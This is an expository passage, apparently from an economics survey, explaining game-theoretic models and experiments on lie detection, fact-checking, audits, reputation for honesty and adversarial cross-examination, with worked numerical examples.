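Checking can still deter some senders without a fine if there are more than two states. In Sadakane and Tam's model, every state between 0 and 1 is equally likely and the sender always wants the highest possible action. After hearing her claim, the receiver can pay c to learn whether it is true. The check is always accurate, but it doesn't reveal the state.

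In the worked example, the cost of checking, c, is about 0.087. Senders above 0.5 truthfully say "at least 0.5", and senders below 0.25 falsely say the same. Those in between truthfully say "between 0.25 and 0.5", and the receiver chooses 0.375 without checking. When he hears "at least 0.5", he chooses 0.75 if a check confirms the claim, 0.125 if it exposes a lie, and 0.54 if he doesn't check.

The value of checking a claim is w(1 − w)D², where w is the share of such claims that are lies and D is the distance between the honest senders' average state and the liars'. Here it is 1/3 × 2/3 × 0.625², or 0.087, which equals the cost, so the receiver is willing to check at random. If the sender's payoff rises in proportion to the action, the receiver checks 40 percent of the time, and a liar gets 0.375 on average, the same as a sender who makes the middle claim. A sender at 0.4 has no reason to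 exaggerate either, because if the receiver caught her, he would take her for one of the low senders and choose 0.125.

The receiver does better still in an equilibrium with more precise claims. At c = 0.04, senders above 0.47 state their exact state, and each sender below 0.07 imitates one of them. Senders between 0.07 and 0.47 say only that the state is somewhere in that range, and the receiver never checks this claim, because their states are too close together for a check to be worth its cost. (With Dziuda and Salas's automatic detector, which costs nothing to use, middle senders state theirs exactly.)

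In this equilibrium, only 4 percent of claims that the state is 1 are false, but the receiver checks 71 percent of all such claims. When he finds that one is false, he changes his action from 0.96 to 0. About half of the claims that the state is just above 0.47 are false, but he checks hardly any of them, because a sender whose lie goes undetected there gains almost nothing compared with making the vague claim.

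### Why the benefit comes from deterrence

Sadakane and Tam prove that in the receiver's best equilibrium, the information from each check is worth exactly what the check costs him. If it were worth more, he would check the claim every time, and liars would do no better than senders who made the vague claim. Some liars could then switch to the vague claim, which would save him the cost of checking them without making his decisions worse.

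The receiver's entire gain comes from how senders behave when they know he might check. In the worked example, his average loss, including the cost of checks, is 0.078, compared with 0.083 if he learned nothing. If he skipped every check and senders behaved as before, his loss would still be 0.078. He gains because the middle senders separate themselves from the rest, which they would stop doing if they knew he never checked.

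This deterrence works only if the receiver starts out suspicious enough. A liar who escapes a check must seem better than the average sender, or she would have no reason to lie. If the average sender is already very good, almost everyone making the claim must then be honest, so it isn't worth checking. At c = 0.16, checking is useless if the average state is 0.8 or more. Sadakane and Tam compare this with the police, who usually interrogate only people they think are likely to be guilty.

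### When it helps to learn less about a liar

Suppose a check revealed the state itself. A sender at 0.4 could then claim 1 without risk. If the receiver checked, he would choose 0.4, just as if she had been honest, and if he didn't check, he might choose something higher. Every sender would exaggerate, so he would learn nothing from their claims. He would either pay to check everybody or, if a check cost more than 0.083, check nobody.

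When a check reveals only whether a claim is true or false, a sender caught lying may be mistaken for someone worse, which deters her from lying. The figures in the table follow from Sadakane and Tam's equations, and the losses include the cost of checking.

| Cost of a check | Senders who lie | Senders who stay vague | Receiver's loss with lie detection | Receiver's loss with state verification |
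|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5% | 20% | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| 0.04 | 7% | 40% | 0.029 | 0.040 |
| 0.16 | 6% | 80% | 0.075 | 0.083 |

Buyers facing the committed car dealer, by contrast, gained more from a mechanic than from a lie detector. Those cars were only good or bad, so exposing a lie revealed the state, and nobody could fear being taken for something worse. Fines would also weaken the case for lie detection, because a receiver who learned the state could punish an exaggeration directly.

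Sadakane and Tam apply their result to fact-checking organisations, which can focus on judging politicians' statements or on explaining the issues. They argue that judging statements can serve the public better because it deters lying. The argument best fits a fact-check that only labels a statement "false", because one that also gives the correct facts is closer to state verification.

How broad a claim is can also matter. In another of their examples, 80 percent of products have quality 0, 10 percent have quality 0.8 and 10 percent have quality 1, and a check costs 0.2025. Checking the claim "0.8" is never worthwhile, because even if half of the sellers who made it were lying, the check would be worth only 0.16. The claim "at least 0.8" also covers the best products, which makes it just worth checking. When most products are bad, a quality label with a wider range can therefore help buyers,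 although here the average loss falls only from 0.085 to 0.083.

### Fact-checkers who set a policy in advance

In *Communication with Strategic Fact-Checking* (Levkun, 2022), a third party pays for the checks and commits in advance to how often it will check each claim. Suppose that, in the car market with no fines, a check establishes whether a claim is true 80 percent of the time and otherwise produces no result. Buyers then refuse any car that has not passed a check. All 100 owners of good cars say "good" in the hope of passing one, and at least 100 of the 200 owners of bad cars say it too. If fewer did, buyers would trust unverified claims, and then all 200 would lie.

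Checking all 200 claims lets 80 good cars sell, so it is worthwhile if each check costs less than 0.4 times the value of a right decision. Checking half of them would halve both the benefit and the cost, so the best policy is to check every such claim or none. The fact-checker's commitment removes the temptation to skip checks. Even with full checking, though, at least half of the owners of bad cars lie, because getting caught leaves them no worse off.

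Buyers can do better with a fact-checker whose interests differ from their own. A sellers' association, like a consumer group, would want to verify good cars that buyers would otherwise refuse. If it valued a sale highly enough, it would pay for checks that the consumer group found too expensive. An organisation that wanted sales to fail would never check in this market, since buyers already refuse unverified cars. If buyers would instead buy without any information, that organisation would be willing to check and the sellers' association would not.

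Adding a second fact-checker can reduce the share of claims that get verified, because each would rather leave the checking to the other. If both share the buyers' interests and a check costs 0.3, in one equilibrium each successfully checks a claim only 25 percent of the time. Together they verify 44 percent of claims, while one working alone would verify 80 percent. Levkun cites a finding by Lim that the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker and PolitiFact both checked only one statement in ten. That is consistent with free riding, but also with two small organisations choosing from a very large number of statements.

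### Audits with fines

Unlike Levkun's fact-checker, which can commit but cannot impose fines, auditors in an older literature can do both. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) used the cost of checking to explain simple debt contracts. A firm owes its lenders a fixed sum, and they pay to examine its finances only if it says it can't repay them. The two sides agree on this in advance, so the lenders don't have to decide afterwards whether an examination is worth the money.

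Later models allow the auditor to check at random. *Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987) studies an authority that wants to collect money from people whose wealth it cannot see. Suppose people have either 40 or 100, and the authority wants an average of 20 from the poor and 60 from the rich. It can take everything from anyone it catches lying. If everyone who reports 40 pays 20, the authority must audit half of them. A rich person who pretends to be poor then pays either 20 or 100, which averages 60, so she gains nothing by lying.

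The authority can cut its audits to 40 percent of the people who report 40 by charging them about 33 at first and refunding all of it when an audit confirms their report. Honest poor people still pay 20 on average, and a rich liar still pays 60, because she pays the higher initial charge and can never get the refund. Border and Sobel find that efficient schemes use both random audits and refunds. The authority audits people less often the more wealth they report, since people are tempted to report too little. Mookherjee and Png (1989) also allow random audits, in a study of insurance and redistribution.

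If the fine for lying is large enough, rare audits can keep everyone honest. But every audit then confirms an honest report, so an authority that could change its mind would save money by cancelling the audits. The threat therefore works only if people believe the authority will carry them out. They might believe this if the authority deals with the public repeatedly and wants to keep a reputation for checking.

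### Do politicians respond to the threat of a check?

Nyhan and Reifler (2014), in *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, tested deterrence on 1,169 state legislators in nine US states before the November 2012 election. PolitiFact, which rates politicians' statements on a scale from "true" to "pants on fire", had a local partner in each state. The researchers sent a randomly chosen third of the legislators three letters about the damage that a bad rating could do to their reputation and chances of re-election. Another third got letters saying only that a study of politicians' accuracy was under way, and the rest got nothing. The last two groups did not differ significantly, so Nyhan and Reifler combined them.

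| | Warned about fact-checking | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Negative PolitiFact rating | 4 (1.0%) | 14 (1.8%) |
| Accuracy questioned in the news | 1 (0.3%) | 8 (1.0%) |
| Either | 5 (1.3%) | 22 (2.8%) |

The warnings appear to have cut public criticism of legislators' accuracy by about half, but the estimate rests on only 27 legislators. The p-value is 0.028 in a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the expected direction, and would be about 0.056 in a two-sided test. The fall in PolitiFact ratings taken alone was not significant even in a one-sided test. The study measured criticism rather than accuracy itself, since nobody could check everything the legislators said. The warned legislators did not get less news coverage, but they may have made fewer specific factual claims.

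Sadakane and Tam cite this experiment as evidence that fact-checking deters lies. It suggests that politicians care about exposure, but it can't show whether they fear being taken for something worse than they are, as in the model, or simply fear embarrassment. The letters also reminded legislators of the risk without changing the actual rate of checking.

In a later experiment, reported in *Fact-Checking Politicians*, Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026) followed 55 Italian members of parliament for 16 weeks in 2021. In each of ten weeks, they randomly chose one who had made an incorrect statement the week before. The fact-checking organisation Pagella Politica then published a check of one such statement and tagged the politician on Twitter. Advertisements around the parliament publicised these checks to the other members, so that any difference would come from being checked and not just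 from knowing about the risk.

The ten politicians whose statements Pagella Politica checked had been making 0.67 incorrect statements a week, and their rate fell by 0.38 relative to the other politicians. The effect lasted up to eight weeks. Some of the fall would probably have happened anyway, because the lottery picked people who had just made a mistake. Politicians who were eligible that week but were not drawn also improved, though less than half as much. Comparing only eligible politicians gives a reduction of 0.27.

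The number of correct statements hardly changed, but the politicians spoke somewhat less, and more of what they said was too vague to check. Vagueness also protects the middle senders in Sadakane and Tam's model, but they use it to avoid a risky lie, whereas the Italian politicians seem to have replaced false claims with vague ones. Mattozzi and colleagues point out that voters benefit from this switch if vague claims persuade them less than false ones, but the experiment did not measure how persuasive either kind was.

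They suggest that each further exposure harms a politician more than the last, since politicians whom Pagella Politica had already criticised in the previous year responded more strongly. Only two of the ten politicians had been criticised that year, so the evidence for this explanation is weak.

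## Reputation when only some lies come to light

A sender who expects to speak to the same audience again has a reason to be honest even if nobody fines her for lying, because people may stop believing her if a lie comes to light. Whether this keeps her honest depends on the detection rate, how much she cares about the future, and what later receivers can see of her past.

### The loss of trust as a penalty

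Suppose trust is worth v to the sender in each period she has it, and a lie brings her an extra gain g. The receiver detects a lie with probability q, never flags a true statement, and never believes her again after catching her in a lie. She values a payoff in the next period at δ times the same payoff now, where δ is less than 1.

An honest sender's payoffs add up to v + δv + δ²v + …, which equals v/(1 − δ). If she lies today, she puts everything from tomorrow onwards, δv/(1 − δ), at risk with probability q. She therefore stays honest if

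g ≤ δqv/(1 − δ)

With δ = 0.9, v = 0.5 and g = 1, being trusted in the future is worth 4.5 to the sender, so the receiver must catch at least 1/4.5, or about 22 percent, of lies to deter her from lying.

If the detector also flags true statements with probability r, an honest sender keeps her trust from one period to the next only with probability 1 − r. The value V of being trusted then satisfies V = v + δ(1 − r)V, so V = v/(1 − δ(1 − r)). A lie raises the chance of losing this from r to q, and the condition becomes

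g ≤ δ(q − r)v/(1 − δ(1 − r))

With r = 0.05, V falls from 5 to 3.45 and the minimum q rises to 0.37. Five percentage points of that rise occur because only the difference between q and r deters lying, as with a one-shot penalty. The other ten occur because trust is worth less to a sender who will probably lose it by accident.

| Discount factor δ | Lowest q if r = 0 | Lowest q if r = 0.05 | Lowest q if r = 0.10 |
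|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

Without false alarms, a patient enough sender will be honest however weak the detector is. With false alarms at rate r, she will be honest only if the detection rate is above r(1 + g/v), no matter how patient she is. This threshold is 15 percent when r is 5 percent. If r is above 26 percent, a sender with δ = 0.9 will lie even if the detector catches every lie.

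### Many lies, many chances to get caught

A detector with q = 0.1 usually misses a single lie, but the probability that it catches at least one of twenty independent lies is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 0.88. It can still fail to deter habitual liars. With the numbers above (δ = 0.9 and r = 0), a sender who lies in every period lasts ten periods on average. She will almost certainly be caught eventually, but her expected gains before then outweigh her losses afterward. Her discounted payoff is 1.5/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or 7.9, compared with 5 for honesty.

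False alarms also accumulate. If r is 0.05, the detector will flag at least one of twenty true statements with probability 0.64, so a single flag is weak evidence of lying. The number of flags is much better evidence. The figure of 0.88 assumes that each lie is detected independently of the others. If the detector cannot detect a particular kind of lie, a sender can repeat it indefinitely without being caught.

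### Building credibility in order to spend it

In the calculation above, the receiver knows what the sender wants. In Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), the receiver doesn't know this and can learn about the sender's motives only from how reliable she has been. An enemy then has a reason to behave like a friend until she gains more from deceiving the receiver than from keeping his trust.

A two-period example shows the trade-off. The receiver thinks the sender is equally likely to be a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, who wants to make the receiver's squared error as large as possible. He learns the true state after each decision. If the second decision matters four times as much as the first, the enemy tells the truth in the first period 59 percent of the time. When she tells the truth, the receiver's belief that she is a friend rises from 50 to 63 percent, and she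 lies in the second period. If both decisions matter equally, she starts with the truth only 32 percent of the time. She never starts with the truth all the time, because early honesty would then not raise the receiver's belief that she is a friend.

If only half of first-period lies came to light, the 59 percent figure would fall to 26 percent. When detection is weak, the enemy has less need to be honest early on. A clean record is also less convincing, because some liars have one.

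Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extend Sobel's model to a sender whose own information is unreliable, such as a financial guru. A lie here means a statement that contradicts what the sender believes. The public can see that a forecast was wrong, but not whether the guru was lying or mistaken. Suppose her information is right 75 percent of the time. An honest guru then makes a wrong forecast 25 percent of the time, and one who reverses her information in a fifth of her forecasts is wrong 35 percent of the time. A wrong forecast therefore multiplies the odds that she is honest by only 25/35, or 0.71, and a correct one multiplies them by 1.15.

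Benabou and Laroque conclude that such a person can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson later observe, in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (2003), that she eventually reveals her type in equilibria of this model where her behaviour depends only on her current reputation. The two results are compatible because no single forecast proves that she is dishonest, but the public's belief that she is honest still drifts towards zero.

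### Well-meaning advisers who lie

Reputation can also make an honest person lie. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, gives the example of a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a bad way to address racism. If she says so, the policy maker will think it more likely that she is racist and will discount her advice on other subjects. She may therefore recommend affirmative action against her judgement, purely so that the policy maker will listen to her later.

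In Morris's model, the state is 0 or 1 and the adviser's information is right with probability γ. A good adviser wants what the decision maker wants, while a bad one always wants a higher action. If γ = 0.75, the adviser is equally likely to be good or bad, and a bad adviser always says "1", the adviser's reputation changes as follows.

| What she says | How it turns out | Belief that she is good |
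|---|---|---|
| "0" | right or wrong | 100% |
| "1" | right | 43% |
| "1" | wrong | 20% |

Saying "1" damages her reputation even when she is right, because bad advisers say it more often. She accepts this damage if the current decision matters enough. In this example, the good adviser stops being fully truthful only if the next decision matters about twelve times as much as the present one. Morris proves that the first message conveys no information if the next decision matters enough. By contrast, caring more about the future always made honesty easier in the basic condition at the start, where the sender lost trust for saying something false rather than for sounding like a biased person.

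This result requires the adviser's information to be noisy. If it were perfect, the decision maker could treat any false statement as proof of bias, and an adviser who cared enough about the future would tell the truth. The result also depends on the direction of the bias. The enemy in Sobel's model wants the opposite of what the receiver wants in every state, so neither message is suspicious in itself and a good adviser loses nothing by being honest.

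Morris finds that the decision maker may still gain from keeping track of reputations, because biased advisers sometimes moderate their advice and he learns whom to trust. *Good Lies* (2019) adds that some lying can help him learn this. If most false reports come from biased advisers, the reports reveal who those advisers are, and learning this may justify a few bad decisions now if later decisions matter enough.

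### What later receivers can see

The receivers in these models see how every statement turned out, but in *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) they see much less. A firm announces what it will do, such as provide high quality, and each new customer learns only whether it kept its word in the past, or a noisy signal of this. The firm may be an honest type, which chooses its announcements strategically but always keeps its word, or an opportunist.

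Suppose customers think there is a 1 percent chance that the firm is honest, and the announcement itself tells them nothing about its type. Whenever they think the firm is at least as likely to break its word as to keep it, and the firm keeps its word, their belief that it is honest at least doubles. This can happen at most six times, because a seventh doubling would take the belief past 100 percent. If customers heard about only 20 percent of broken promises, the limit would rise to 43. Weak detection therefore delays trust but doesn't prevent it, and a patient firm can tolerate the delay.

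But announcements can reveal something about the firm. If customers believe that only opportunists promise high quality, honest firms will promise low quality and deliver it, so nothing ever corrects the belief. Fudenberg and colleagues show that this problem disappears if there is a small chance in each period that the firm has only one option. For example, an inspection might force the firm to provide high quality, and then even an honest firm must announce it. In their product example, suppose that high quality is worth committing to half of the time, which would give the firm an average payoff of 0.5. If each option is the only one available 1 percent of the time, a patient firm gets at least 0.46 in every equilibrium, whereas it may get nothing if both options are always available.

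Pei (2020), in *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost*, instead assumes that each receiver sees every past message and state, so all lies eventually come to light, but doesn't know how much the sender dislikes lying. Suppose that a dealer offers one car per period, a third of her cars are good, and she doesn't mind lying. If she could bind herself to a rule for when to lie, she could sell two thirds of her cars. If she couldn't, and buyers knew that she didn't mind lying, she could sell no more than a third on average, as if she were always honest. This is because buyers can see that she lied about a particular car but not whether her rule called for that lie.

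A patient dealer can sell up to 53 percent of her cars if buyers think there is some chance, however small, that lying costs her half the value of a sale. If they think it might cost her 90 percent, she can sell 64 percent. In the equilibria Pei constructs, she mixes lies with true statements, lies for certain only when buyers are almost sure that she has the highest lying cost, and then rebuilds her reputation. It can hurt her if buyers also think she might be a type that dislikes lying even more. Moderately scrupulous types could imitate the stricter one and be trusted more, so they are willing to lie less often, and a lie then points more strongly to the dealer.

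*Persuasion for the Long-Run*, by Best and Quigley, offers a way for receivers to check the sender's rule for when to lie. The sender bases each decision on a private random draw, and later receivers see the result. Pei objects that the sender would have to reveal these draws truthfully against her own interest.

A reputation can form even if no lie is ever detected. In *Marginal Reputation* (Luo and Wolitzky, 2024), receivers see past messages but never past states. Suppose buyers know only that the dealer has called two thirds of her cars "good". She might have called every good car "good" along with half of the bad ones, which makes a third of her statements false, or she might have chosen cars at random, which makes five ninths of them false. If she dislikes lying even slightly, she prefers the first method, and buyers can work this out. As long as they think she might be committed to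 this method, a patient dealer can do nearly as well as if she were. The result depends on how the sender's incentives vary with the state. For example, a country that finds fighting more attractive when nobody has attacked it can't build a reputation for fighting only in self-defence.

Online marketplaces usually show buyers a score instead of a full history. Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, study a seller of refurbished phones whose honesty score rises when she admits that a phone is faulty and falls when someone detects a lie. An undetected lie leaves no trace. If she lies about a share u of her faulty phones, the score settles at

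(1 − u)/(1 − u + qu)

With q = 0.3, a seller who lies about half of her faulty phones has a score of 77 percent, although her true honesty rate is 50 percent. In the main example, where 30 percent of phones are good, lying at this rate is her best policy. She makes a sale in 42 percent of periods, compared with 30 percent if buyers correct the score for missed lies, a gain of 41 percent. If buyers make the correction, she gains nothing by managing her score and does best by always lying or never lying.

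Arcaklioglu and Eksin also find that alternating between building up the score and exploiting it earns a seller no more than holding it steady, at least when the score changes slowly. Alternating earns more only in special circumstances, such as seasonal demand. Buyers in their model take the score at face value, which equilibrium theory doesn't allow, but many real buyers probably do the same. Long records are even harder to interpret if sellers can delete bad reviews. In *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023), as a seller's good record grows longer, her reputation improves, but she becomes less likely to supply high quality and more eager to erase any bad record.

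### Why reputations fade

Cripps and colleagues prove that if the evidence about a sender's behaviour is noisy, receivers eventually learn her type, so she can't permanently keep a reputation for behaviour that goes against her immediate interest.

Suppose the receivers are 99.9 percent sure that the sender never lies, and the detector flags lies with probability q = 0.6 and true statements with probability r = 0.05. If an opportunist would lie a tenth of the time, a flag lowers the receivers' confidence only to 99.8 percent, because a false alarm is the most likely explanation. An occasional lie therefore barely harms her reputation. But an opportunist who lies this often gets flagged 10.5 percent of the time instead of 5 percent, and after about 280 statements the accumulated flags would lower the receivers' confidence to around one half.

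False alarms cause the problem, not missed lies. If r is zero, a flag proves that the sender lied, so receivers can punish her however good her reputation was, and the basic condition can keep her honest forever. Cripps and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every signal can occur after every action.

Their result concerns the distant future. They note that a patient sender who starts with some chance of being a committed type still gets close to her best commitment payoff on average, as Fudenberg and Levine had shown, because her reputation lasts long enough to produce most of its value. Someone who meets her late in her career has less reason to rely on that reputation.

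### Forgiveness, reviews and replacement

Receivers can trust even a sender they know is an opportunist if they can punish her. When there are false alarms, ending trust for good after one flag hurts an honest sender more than is needed to deter lying. With q = 0.6, r = 0.05 and the earlier payoffs, receivers need to ignore her for only seven periods after a flag. Being trusted is then worth 4.05 to an honest sender, compared with 3.45 if a single flag ends trust permanently. In the long run she has the receivers' trust about three quarters of the time instead of eventually losing it for good.

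Forgiveness can't prevent all the losses from false alarms. Under any suspension just long enough to deter lying, an honest sender loses rg/(q − r) per period, here 0.09. This equals her expected loss from the smallest one-shot penalty that deters lying. The same loss occurs in Cripps and colleagues' example when the receivers know that the sender is an opportunist.

Permanent punishment ("fool me once, shame on you") is also vulnerable to renegotiation, as *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) points out. If the sender is the only expert available, both sides lose when the receiver ignores her, so they have a reason to agree to start again. A sender who expects this has less to fear from being caught. But lost trust may be hard to rebuild even if the receiver is willing. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), a model of people delegating tasks to AI agents, the user learns how well an agent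 performs only by delegating to it, so once he stops, he gets no new evidence that could change his mind. A suspension with a fixed end avoids this problem because trust returns without new evidence.

Receivers can also wait and review a block of statements together. Suppose they withdraw trust if the detector flags four or more of twenty statements. With the same detector, an honest sender fails this review 1.6 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent if a single flag is enough. A sender who lies every time almost never passes. But one lie in an otherwise honest block raises the chance of failing only to 4.5 percent, so the sender would resist it only if she valued future trust at more than 34 times what the lie gains her. Reviews protect honest senders and stop habitual lying, but they don't deter an occasional lie unless the sender is very patient.

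Cripps and colleagues suggest that lasting reputations need continual new uncertainty about the sender's type, and several earlier models create it by letting her type change over time. Suppose that in each period a firm has a 2 percent chance of getting a new manager without customers noticing, and that half of all managers are honest. Customers can then never be more than 99 percent sure that the current manager is honest, so a flag lowers their confidence by about one point instead of a tenth of a point, which gives managers more reason to avoid one. Their confidence also can't start a new period below 1 percent, so an honest successor can eventually win back the trust that a dishonest manager lost.

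## Opposing advocates, cross-examination and perjury penalties

A judge in a lawsuit hears two senders who want opposite rulings. If the plaintiff says that the brakes failed, the defendant says that they worked, and both know what happened, then exactly one of them is lying. Whether one side's statement is flagged as a lie is therefore also evidence about the other side's statement.

### Flags on two opponents

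Suppose the detector flags a lie with probability q = 0.6 and a true statement with probability r = 0.1. If only the plaintiff testifies, a flag is six times as likely when she is lying as when she is telling the truth, so it multiplies the odds that her claim is false by six. A judge who started at even odds is then 86 percent sure that the claim is false.

If both testify and the detector flags only the plaintiff, the judge compares two possibilities. If the plaintiff is lying, the detector caught a lie and passed a true statement, which has probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If the defendant is lying, it flagged a true statement and missed a lie, which has probability 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. The odds that the plaintiff is lying rise by a factor of 0.54/0.04 = 13.5, and the judge is 93 percent sure of it. The extra factor of 2.25 comes from the detector not flagging the defendant.

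This calculation assumes that each side makes its claim whatever the truth is, and that the two flags are independent given who is lying. The second assumption fails for a juror who decides which side seems less trustworthy and never suspects both. If he suspects the liar 60 percent of the time and the honest side 10 percent of the time, his suspicion shifts the odds by only 6 to 1. Suspecting one side always means clearing the other, so the clearing adds no information.

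Even if the detector's flags are independent, a judge who starts at even odds and rules for the likelier side is right 75 percent of the time whether he hears one advocate or two. With two advocates, the detector flags both or neither in 42 percent of cases, and the judge has to guess. In the other 58 percent, he can be more confident than a single flag would allow. That matters to a receiver who needs a lot of certainty before he acts. A criminal court that convicts only when it is 90 percent sure could not convict because of a flag on a lone defendant, but it could if the detector also passed the prosecutor.

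### Rivals who can hide facts and rivals who can lie

Competition between rivals can also bring out the truth without a lie detector. In 1986, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied interested parties who can hide facts but cannot lie about them. According to *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (2021), they showed that when such parties compete, the whole truth sometimes comes out even if the receiver isn't sceptical. If every fact that hurts one side helps the other, one of them always wants to disclose it. The unravelling argument, by contrast, works only if the receiver assumes the worst when a party stays silent.

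This works less well if the parties can lie but lose something by doing so. *Competition in costly talk* (Vaccari, 2023) studies two senders who both know the state, want opposite decisions and lose more from bigger lies. A courtroom example in Vaccari's *Efficient communication in organizations* shows why complete honesty can't be sustained. The state is the strength of the evidence for innocence, and the judge should acquit if it is zero or more. Each lawyer gains 1 from winning and loses an amount equal to the size of any lie she tells.

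Suppose that both lawyers always told the truth. The judge would still need a rule for what to do if the prosecutor said −0.3 and the defence said 0.2. If the rule were to acquit, the defence would say 0.2 whenever the truth was −0.3, accepting a penalty of 0.5 to gain 1. If the rule were to convict, the prosecutor would say −0.3 whenever the truth was 0.2, accepting the same penalty.

In the equilibrium that Vaccari favours, both lawyers are honest when the evidence is lopsided, and in close cases each sometimes reports truthfully and sometimes exaggerates. If they have similar costs and stakes, the judge sides with whichever report is more extreme and is sometimes wrong. In other equilibria he always decides correctly, but Vaccari considers these fragile because the judge must attribute any unexpected report to a lawyer acting against her own interests.

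Honesty becomes possible again if the lawyers speak in turn and the second hears the first. Suppose the prosecutor speaks first, winning is worth 1 to the defence, and the expected penalty for a lie equals its distance from the truth. If the prosecutor says that the suspect is guilty, the judge acquits only if the defence claims that the evidence for innocence is at least 1. If the suspect is guilty, the true state is below 0, so the penalty for that claim exceeds 1 and the defence won't make it. If the true state is 0.2, the penalty is 0.8, so the defence will make it. A prosecutor who falsely said −0.3 in that case would face a penalty of 0.5 and still lose, so she tells the truth and the defence never has to exaggerate. The burden of proof works here because only someone with a good case gains by meeting it. The judge must know roughly how large the penalties for lying are and how much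 winning is worth, which is difficult when one lawyer's client faces prison.

Consulting several experts on the same side is a weaker safeguard. Vaccari shows that they can all be honest if the judge distrusts them whenever they disagree, but they can get around this by agreeing on a lie beforehand. Opponents would not agree on a lie, because any change in the ruling hurts one of them.

Adding a second, opposed source does not always help the receiver. Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, find that it helps if the second source's lying costs are high enough. Such a source makes few misleading claims but still limits how far the first can exaggerate. However, a very sceptical receiver can learn nearly everything from a single source, and adding a rival may leave him worse off.

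Two experiments on competition between senders had different results. In Vaccari (2022), *Welfare in Experimental News Markets*, adding a second sender with the opposite interest did not increase the information that receivers got, and the senders spent more on lies than they gained. Rentschler and Samad (2026), in *Reducing misinformation on social media*, found that competition raised the average accuracy of messages from 74 to 81 percent. Their senders could not lie. Instead, each sender paid for a level of accuracy that the receiver could see, and when there were two senders, only one could have her message accepted. Vaccari's experiment is closer to a court case because its senders pushed for opposite decisions, whereas Rentschler and Samad's competed to be the more reliable source.

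Rentschler and Samad also tested a filter that deleted a quarter of false messages. In theory, senders should respond by paying for less accuracy, because a message that has passed the filter is more credible. A receiver who normally insists on 75 percent accuracy should accept 69 percent. In the experiment, average accuracy was 75 percent with the filter and 74 percent without it, which was not a significant difference.

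### A checker who can test only one side

In *Why Us and not Them?*, Andreottola and Louis-Sidois (2025) model two politicians debating an issue on which at least one has a true fact to offer. A politician who has none can invent one. A fact-checker has time to check only one claim. A politician caught inventing a fact loses the election and also suffers some shame.

Suppose politician A lacks a true fact on 40 percent of issues and politician B on 30 percent, and that the shame is worth 0.3 of an election win. The equilibrium formulas then imply that A invents a fact half the time when she lacks one, and B two thirds of the time. Each therefore makes a false claim on 20 percent of issues. If A's claims were more likely to be false than B's, the fact-checker would always check A, and A would stop inventing facts. When the fact-checker confirms one politician's claim, voters' belief in the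 other's claim falls from 71 to 60 percent, much as silence about one advocate counts against the other.

A neutral fact-checker should therefore find the same share of false claims on both sides, even if one side has the facts against it more often. PolitiFact's record from 2009 to 2013 does not fit this. It checked about 2,200 claims by Republicans and rated 69 percent of them half-true or worse, compared with 56 percent of about 1,200 claims by Democrats. Andreottola and Louis-Sidois show that a strong bias in favour of Democrats could produce this pattern. A mild preference for catching Democrats could also produce it, if the facts were against Republicans more often and the shame of exposure was small, because Democrats would lie less under the closer scrutiny.

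These conclusions depend on politicians adjusting their claims to the risk of a check. The model also assumes that the fact-checker doesn't pick out the most suspicious-looking claims, though real fact-checkers probably do. If they are better at this with one party than with the other, the shares could differ without any bias or difference in honesty.

### The opponent as detector

In common-law trials, the opposing lawyer acts as the detector. DeBenedetto and Peruzzi (2026) describe cross-examination as an attempt to produce higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how far the judge should trust the testimony. For example, showing that an eyewitness wasn't wearing glasses bears on how reliable the testimony is, but isn't direct evidence of who committed the robbery.

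In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi (2026) study cross-examination by a lawyer who wants to discredit the witness whether or not she is honest. In their main example, the plaintiff and defendant are equally likely to be in the right. There is always a first document, which points to the right side 70 percent of the time, and in half the cases there is also a second, which proves who is right. Both sides spend money searching for the documents. Neither side can forge one, but a plaintiff who finds both can show the first if it is favourable and hide the second if it is damaging. If the defendant hasn't found the second document, her lawyer can only cross-examine.

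A lie detector would miss this, because the plaintiff has said nothing false. In the table, q is the probability that a plaintiff hiding a document fails cross-examination, and r is the probability that one hiding nothing fails. Redirect is further questioning by a witness's own lawyer after cross-examination.

| | No cross-examination | Cross-examination only | With redirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff finds the evidence | 86% | 79% | 84% |
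| Defendant finds the evidence | 50% | 31% | 41% |
| Detection rate q | none | 85% | 55% |
| False-alarm rate r | none | 44% | 5% |
| Correct rulings | 76.8% | 73.7% | 77.4% |

Cross-examination alone makes the rulings worse. The cross-examiner chooses questions that make as many plaintiffs fail as possible while the judge is still willing to rule against those who do. Out of 100 plaintiffs who show only a favourable first document that the defendant can't answer, about 17 are hiding the second. Under questioning, 15 of those 17 fail, but so do 36 of the 83 who are hiding nothing. About half of the 51 who fail deserve to win, so the judge would do equally well if he ignored the failures. He rules against all of them, so more of his mistakes now favour the defendant and fewer favour the plaintiff. The committed car dealer exploits buyers in the same way by lying just enough to leave them indifferent.

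Accuracy falls because cross-examination leads both sides to search less for evidence. The defendant can cross-examine instead of finding the second document, and the plaintiff is less likely to win even with good evidence.

Redirect examination repairs most of this damage. The plaintiff's lawyer can ask the questions that the cross-examiner avoided, so the cross-examiner has to choose a test that will survive them. Out of 100 plaintiffs in the same position, only about 4 honest ones now fail, along with 8 who are hiding something. Fluet and Lanzi show that a neutral judge who could ask the same questions would get the same result, which is relevant to legal systems where judges do most of the questioning.

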